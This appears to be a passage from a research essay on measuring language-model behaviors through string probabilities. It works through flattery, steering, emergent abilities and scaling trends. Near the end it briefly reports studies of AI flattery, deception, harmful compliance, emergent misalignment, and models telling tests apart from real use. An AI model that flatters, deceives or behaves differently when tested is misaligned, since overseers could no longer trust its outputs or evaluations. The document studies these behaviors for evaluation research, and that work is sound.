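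For less obvious behaviors, such as flattery, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would be quite good. Subtracting out the false positives requires knowing their rate precisely, since an error of 0.0001 in that rate is as large as the behavior rate in the example. Even showing with 95% confidence that a judge's false-positive rate is below 0.00001 would take about 300,000 harmless responses with no false alarms. It is much easier to have a person or a better judge recheck the 51 responses flagged out of every 10,000, although this can't recover real cases that the original judge missed.

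## When does string probability track behavior, including across model sizes?

It would save a lot of sampling and judging if changes in a target string's probability matched changes in the behavior. With Δ for the change between two prompts, two stages of training or two models,

Δ log p(s) = Δ log P(S) + Δ log p(s|S).

A string's log-probability changes by the same amount as the log-probability of the behavior only if the string's share of the responses that show the behavior stays constant. This share can be small. If the string makes up one in a thousand of those responses in two models, and the second model is twice as likely to produce the string, then it is also twice as likely to show the behavior. But we can't work out how common the behavior is in either model from the string's probability alone.

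Small changes in the string's share of the behavior's probability have little effect. The string's log-probability still moves in the same direction as the behavior's unless the share moves the opposite way by at least as large a factor. A large share also limits the error in the size of the change. If the string makes up at least a fraction c of the behavior's probability in both cases, the error in the log-probability change is at most −log c, which is 0.11 for c = 0.9 but 4.6, or a factor of 100, for c = 0.01.

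Comparisons between prompts often violate the condition, because the question affects how the model words its answer. Suppose a model agrees with the user half the time, whether he asks "Is that right?" or "What do you think of my argument?" The reply "Yes." might make up 20% of the agreeing replies to the first question and 0.1% of those to the second. Its log-probability would then be −2.3 for the first and −7.6 for the second, even though the model agrees equally often.

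Training can change the share just as much. In the refusal experiments with filtered data, the preferred refusals became far less likely while the model refused more often. Comparing checkpoints only a few training steps apart doesn't necessarily help, because the share and the behavior both change less. Models from different developers also differ in training data and house style, so there is little reason to expect a phrase to have the same share in each.

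### Exact strings and closed lists

If the behavior is to produce one exact text, such as continuing a book passage word for word, the wording share is 1 by definition. The right quantity for the passage is its prefix probability, because the model has reproduced the passage whatever it writes next. If near-copies also count, the share can drop a lot, as it did for the passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The share can also be below 1 for a leaked password, because a model can reveal it at the start of a reply or in the middle of a paragraph, and scoring the password alone covers only the first case.

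String probability also tracks behavior well when the possible answers form a closed set and the behavior is the choice itself. If a prompt lists two options and the model must reply with one letter, the probabilities of the two letters describe almost everything it can do. The letter can also predict a later action, as it did in the constrained tool-call test. This doesn't carry over to prompts that don't list options.

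### Sentences that differ in one respect

The third favorable case is a pair of sentences that match in everything except the property of interest. The theory that Hu and colleagues give for grammar adds up the ways a sentence could have come about, with m for the message and g for whether the writer expressed it correctly (1) or with an error (0):

P(s) = Σ P(s|m, g) × P(g|m) × P(m), where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g.

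They assume that errors are rare, that they are about equally likely for every message, and that an ungrammatical sentence usually stays close to the correct one. A grammatical sentence s then gets nearly all its probability from its own message m, so log P(s) is approximately log P(m). The same sentence with one error has a log-probability of approximately log P(m) minus a penalty that is about the same for every pair.

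Suppose one message has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, another has 10⁻¹⁴, and an error makes a sentence a thousand times less likely:

| | Correct sentence | Sentence with one error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common message | −23.0 | −29.9 | 6.9 |
| Rare message | −32.2 | −39.1 | 6.9 |

Within each pair, the correct sentence scores higher. But the correct sentence about the rare message scores lower than the incorrect sentence about the common one, so no single cutoff can separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. In practice, GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

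Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the two log-probabilities in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker in pairs whose meanings were less similar. The difference between the two log-probabilities also correlated with how much better people rated the grammatical sentence. This correlation was weaker for loosely matched pairs in English, but there was no clear pattern in Chinese.

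However, the theory is limited as an account of dispositions because Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording. They treat "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as different messages, although the two sentences mean the same thing. This assumption is harmless for testing whether a model prefers correct grammar, but it leaves out the wording share, which is the main problem in measuring a behavior.

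For example, we might test for flattery by comparing the probabilities of "Your essay is excellent" and "Your essay is poor", which differ only in the last word. Suppose a model praises half of all essays and politely criticizes the other half. If the first sentence makes up 1% of its praise and the second makes up 0.01% of its criticism, the first is 100 times as likely, and the model appears to flatter because it words its criticism politely.

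### Reading probabilities or asking the model

Researchers can also learn what a model knows about sentences by asking it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares this method with measuring the model's probabilities directly. For example, to test verb agreement, researchers could compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or they could put the same words in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

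The study used four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging one sentence alone, and choosing the better of two sentences. It tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, and put each question to them in three ways. Reading probabilities directly from the model nearly always gave the best results. The less a question resembled next-word prediction, the more weakly the model's answers correlated with those direct probabilities.

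Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. They acknowledge that they tested few models, none of them chat-based, and that they gave no worked examples in the prompts, though such examples could have improved the answers.

This is a good argument for string probability as a measure of knowledge, but it doesn't extend to dispositions. Hu and Levy compare string probabilities to a speaker's competence and prompted answers to performance. A disposition is a kind of performance. If a model knows that a user is wrong and agrees anyway, a study of flattery should count the agreement.

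In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on three models with seven billion parameters, each with and without instruction training. Their hardest pairs reverse the roles in a sentence, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Using the same words in both sentences removes the effect of rare words. The models gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability in 71% to 82% of pairs, compared with 95% for human ratings. When Kauf and colleagues prompted the models for a judgment instead, two of the three were at chance with every prompt.

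Mistral was the exception. Instruction training lowered its accuracy on these pairs from 82% to 73% when measured by log-probabilities, but raised it from 63% to 84% when the model was asked to choose between the two sentences. Comparing the two versions on only one measure would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the other. With a different question, the instruction-trained version's accuracy fell to 50%. Newer and larger models probably handle such questions much better.

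Another of their experiments shows that a longer target string can be a worse measure. The sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes sense after a sentence about a canary costume, but not after one about a cute child. The models gave the word "beak" a higher probability in the sensible context in 90% to 99% of cases, but gave the whole sentence a higher probability there in only 76% to 84%. After the odd word, the models adjusted to it and sometimes gave the rest of the sentence a higher probability in the context where it made less sense, which offset part of the difference at "beak".

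### Did the steering work?

Researchers often use string probabilities to check whether an intervention has changed a model. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis et al., 2024) studies steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations to promote some behavior. One method seemed to make Llama 2 7B Chat more willing to accept changes to itself. When asked to authorize a more formal tone, it chose to do so if given two lettered options, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

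They therefore propose testing on open-ended prompts. For each prompt they have GPT-4 write one continuation that shows the behavior and one that opposes it, and they compare the likelihoods of both before and after steering. An intervention aimed at truthfulness worked as intended. On the quarter of examples where the original model's preference was weakest, it raised the truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered the untruthful ones by 0.08. (They rescale the log-likelihoods first, so these numbers don't translate into ratios of probabilities.)

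Steering towards short-sighted choices made both the short-sighted and the patient continuations less likely. The short-sighted ones fell by 0.02 and the patient ones by 0.05, so the gap between them moved in the intended direction. Reporting only the gap would have hidden the fall in the short-sighted continuations. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that they score only two continuations per prompt and that GPT-4's phrasing may be unnatural for Llama 2. Because of these limitations, the numbers don't show where the probability went.

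One of their own examples shows how the probability of a single string can mislead. The prompt offers a new car now or a better one in a year, and the model has to continue the phrase "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". Steering towards short-sightedness raised the probability of "latter", the patient answer, from 0.31 to 0.39. A researcher who used "latter" as the target string would conclude that the model had become more patient.

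But the original model also gave probability to "wait" and "later", which express patience too, and the total for these two words and "latter" fell from 0.48 to 0.39 after steering. The steered model gave a total of 0.56 to short-sighted words such as "immediate" and "shorter", while none of the original model's ten most likely tokens was clearly short-sighted. "Latter" still became more likely, because its share of the patient words' total rose from about 65% to 99%. These figures cover one token of the reply to one prompt, and the rest of the reply could still change direction.

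### Why smooth curves are attractive

String probability is an especially tempting measure when researchers compare models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but small ones don't, so that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. This is a safety concern because a dangerous ability could appear without warning.

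Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, following a power law (N/c)^α with α below zero, then the probability of each correct token is exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly. The chance of passing a test that requires L correct tokens in a row is this probability to the power L, assuming errors are independent. They acknowledge that this assumption is false, but it gives roughly the right shape.

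For an answer of ten tokens, four model sizes might look like this:

| Probability per token | Whole answer correct | Log-probability of answer | Wrong tokens on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | −6.9 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | −3.6 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | −1.1 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 74% | −0.3 | 0.3 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would usually get none right. Accuracy then seems to jump between the second and third sizes, while the log-probability and the number of wrong tokens improve with each increase in size.

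Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this by testing OpenAI's GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems. Giving partial credit made the curves smooth, and using more test questions showed that even the smallest models were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scores, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability.

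Some jumps remain even under a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the probability of the correct answer on MMLU also stayed flat until training loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, both conclude that the choice of score explains only some of the jumps.

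Even with a fixed list of answers, a log-probability that changes smoothly with scale may not predict which answer the model will choose. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests and measured how strongly several scores correlated with training compute on each question. On the harder part of ARC, a school science test, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. It was above 0.75 for only 40% of questions when the score was the correct answer's probability divided by the total probability of all the listed answers, and for even fewer when the score was accuracy.

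A larger model can give the correct answer a higher probability and still choose a wrong one, because the probabilities of wrong answers also change with scale. If the correct answer's probability rises from 1% to 2% while a wrong answer's rises from 0.8% to 3%, the correct answer's log-probability increases by 0.69, but the model switches to the wrong answer. Predicting the model's choice therefore requires forecasting both probabilities.

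Arithmetic is about the best case for this approach, because a sum has one correct answer and usually one way to write it. For a disposition, a string's log-probability can change just as smoothly with model size and still not track how often the model shows the behavior.

### A falling curve for a growing behavior

Suppose a developer trains three sizes of the same model and scores one target string in each:

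| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior probability | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Wording share | 1% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| String probability | 0.00020 | 0.00008 | 0.000032 |
| String log-probability | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.3 |

The string becomes less likely with each increase in model size, while the behavior becomes four times as likely from the smallest model to the largest. At each step, the change in the behavior adds 0.69 to the string's log-probability and the change in the wording share subtracts 1.61, so the log-probability falls by 0.92. If each model is ten times the size of the last, the three string log-probabilities lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size. A perfect fit to them therefore doesn't guarantee that the line describes the behavior.

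Measuring the behavior in only one model doesn't fix this. If the developer samples only the small model, finds a wording share of 1%, and applies that share to the large model, the estimated behavior probability is 0.32%, but the true value is 25 times higher.

The shares could fall like this if larger models phrase the behavior in more varied ways or write longer replies. If larger models instead settle on a stock phrase, the string could become more likely while the behavior becomes rarer.

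### How to check a curve

A developer can test a trend by measuring the behavior directly at several sizes:

1. Choose the prompts, sampling settings, target string and judge in advance, and use the same ones for every model.
2. Sample responses from at least three sizes, have the judge label them, and estimate P(S) for each size.
3. Divide the exact string probability by each estimate to get the wording share, and test whether it changes with size.
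4. Predict P(S) for a larger model that played no part in the fit, then sample from that model and compare.

The first three steps need only a moderate number of samples if the behavior isn't rare. In the example, 2,000 responses per model would give about 40, 80 and 160 cases of the behavior, with typical relative errors of about 16%, 11% and 8%. The estimated shares have about the same relative errors because the string probability is exact. A fivefold fall in the share would be obvious. Ruling out a 20% change would take many more samples, but the developer may not need that precision to detect a behavior that doubles.

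The developer should also calculate the share for each prompt, because the average could stay stable while the share rises on some prompts and falls on others. The developer also needs to check the judge on responses from every model, as in comparisons before and after training.

There is a useful partial test that needs no samples. For two target strings s and t that show the same behavior,

log p(s) − log p(t) = log p(s|S) − log p(t|S).

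If this difference changes with size, at least one of the two shares is changing. A constant difference is weaker evidence, because both strings could be losing their share to a third wording at the same rate.

The string can still be useful when its share of the behavior's probability changes across model sizes. In the example, the share falls by a factor of five at each step, so the developer could predict a share of 0.008% at the next size. If the string's log-probability there is −11.3, the estimated behavior probability is 16%. But extrapolating the sampled rates of 2%, 4% and 8% also gives 16%. The string is worth using only if it predicts the held-out model's behavior better than the sampled rates alone.

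String probability is most likely to help when the behavior is too rare to count at some model sizes. Importance sampling could then estimate P(S), provided the second model covers the wordings well at each size. Comparing model sizes is a different problem from forecasting what happens when one model receives more queries, where only the prompts change.

### Published trends in safety behavior

No published study appears to make this whole check. One of the most careful attempts to fit safety against scale is by Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. He measures the training effort B needed to bring a risk below a fixed level, and fits

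B = a × N^α.

If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than model size. He fixed the analysis in advance and tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. α was −0.05 for correcting false answers, 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions, and 0.89 for flattery, though he treats the flattery result as undetermined.

Canale repeated the first two measurements on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and got similar results, which is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to one model family. But in the tests the model chooses between two answers, and the exponents measure how hard the behavior is to train away, not how often it occurs. He makes no claim about current frontier models.

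He also proves that if a total is the sum of several power laws with different exponents, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates, so a fit on small models underestimates the growth in large ones. The same mathematics applies when adding the probabilities of different wordings. Suppose one wording has a probability of 0.001 at every model size, while another starts at 0.0001 and triples with each step up in size. Their total probability rises by only 18% at the first step but by a factor of 2.5 at the fourth. A researcher who measured only the first wording would see no change.

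Other studies measure model behavior without relying on one string, and they don't agree on a direction:

- *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen3 models on their own outputs. Harmful compliance increased more in larger models, by 64% and 65% on two safety tests for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. Part of the pattern comes from the starting point, because the smaller models were more compliant to begin with.
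- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure code and found more misalignment in larger ones, with a correlation of 0.67. Size explained 45% of the variation, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were responsible for most of the relationship.
- *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that deception tended to decrease with size, but size explained only about a third of the variation.

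These results may all be correct, since they concern different behaviors and kinds of training. But the correlations are so weak that even a direct measure of behavior would poorly predict how a new model behaves. Most comparisons in Canale's review of earlier work cover two to five sizes within one family, and a straight line fits two points perfectly and often fits three quite well.

Research on whether models can tell a test from ordinary use shows that a trend across model sizes can fail when more models are measured. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) based its conclusion on 15 models and left out the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) then applied classifiers to the internal activations of models in two families. The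 classifiers' score, for which chance is 0.5, fell steadily with size in Gemma 2. In Qwen2.5 it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, where extending the earlier rise would have predicted more than 0.79.
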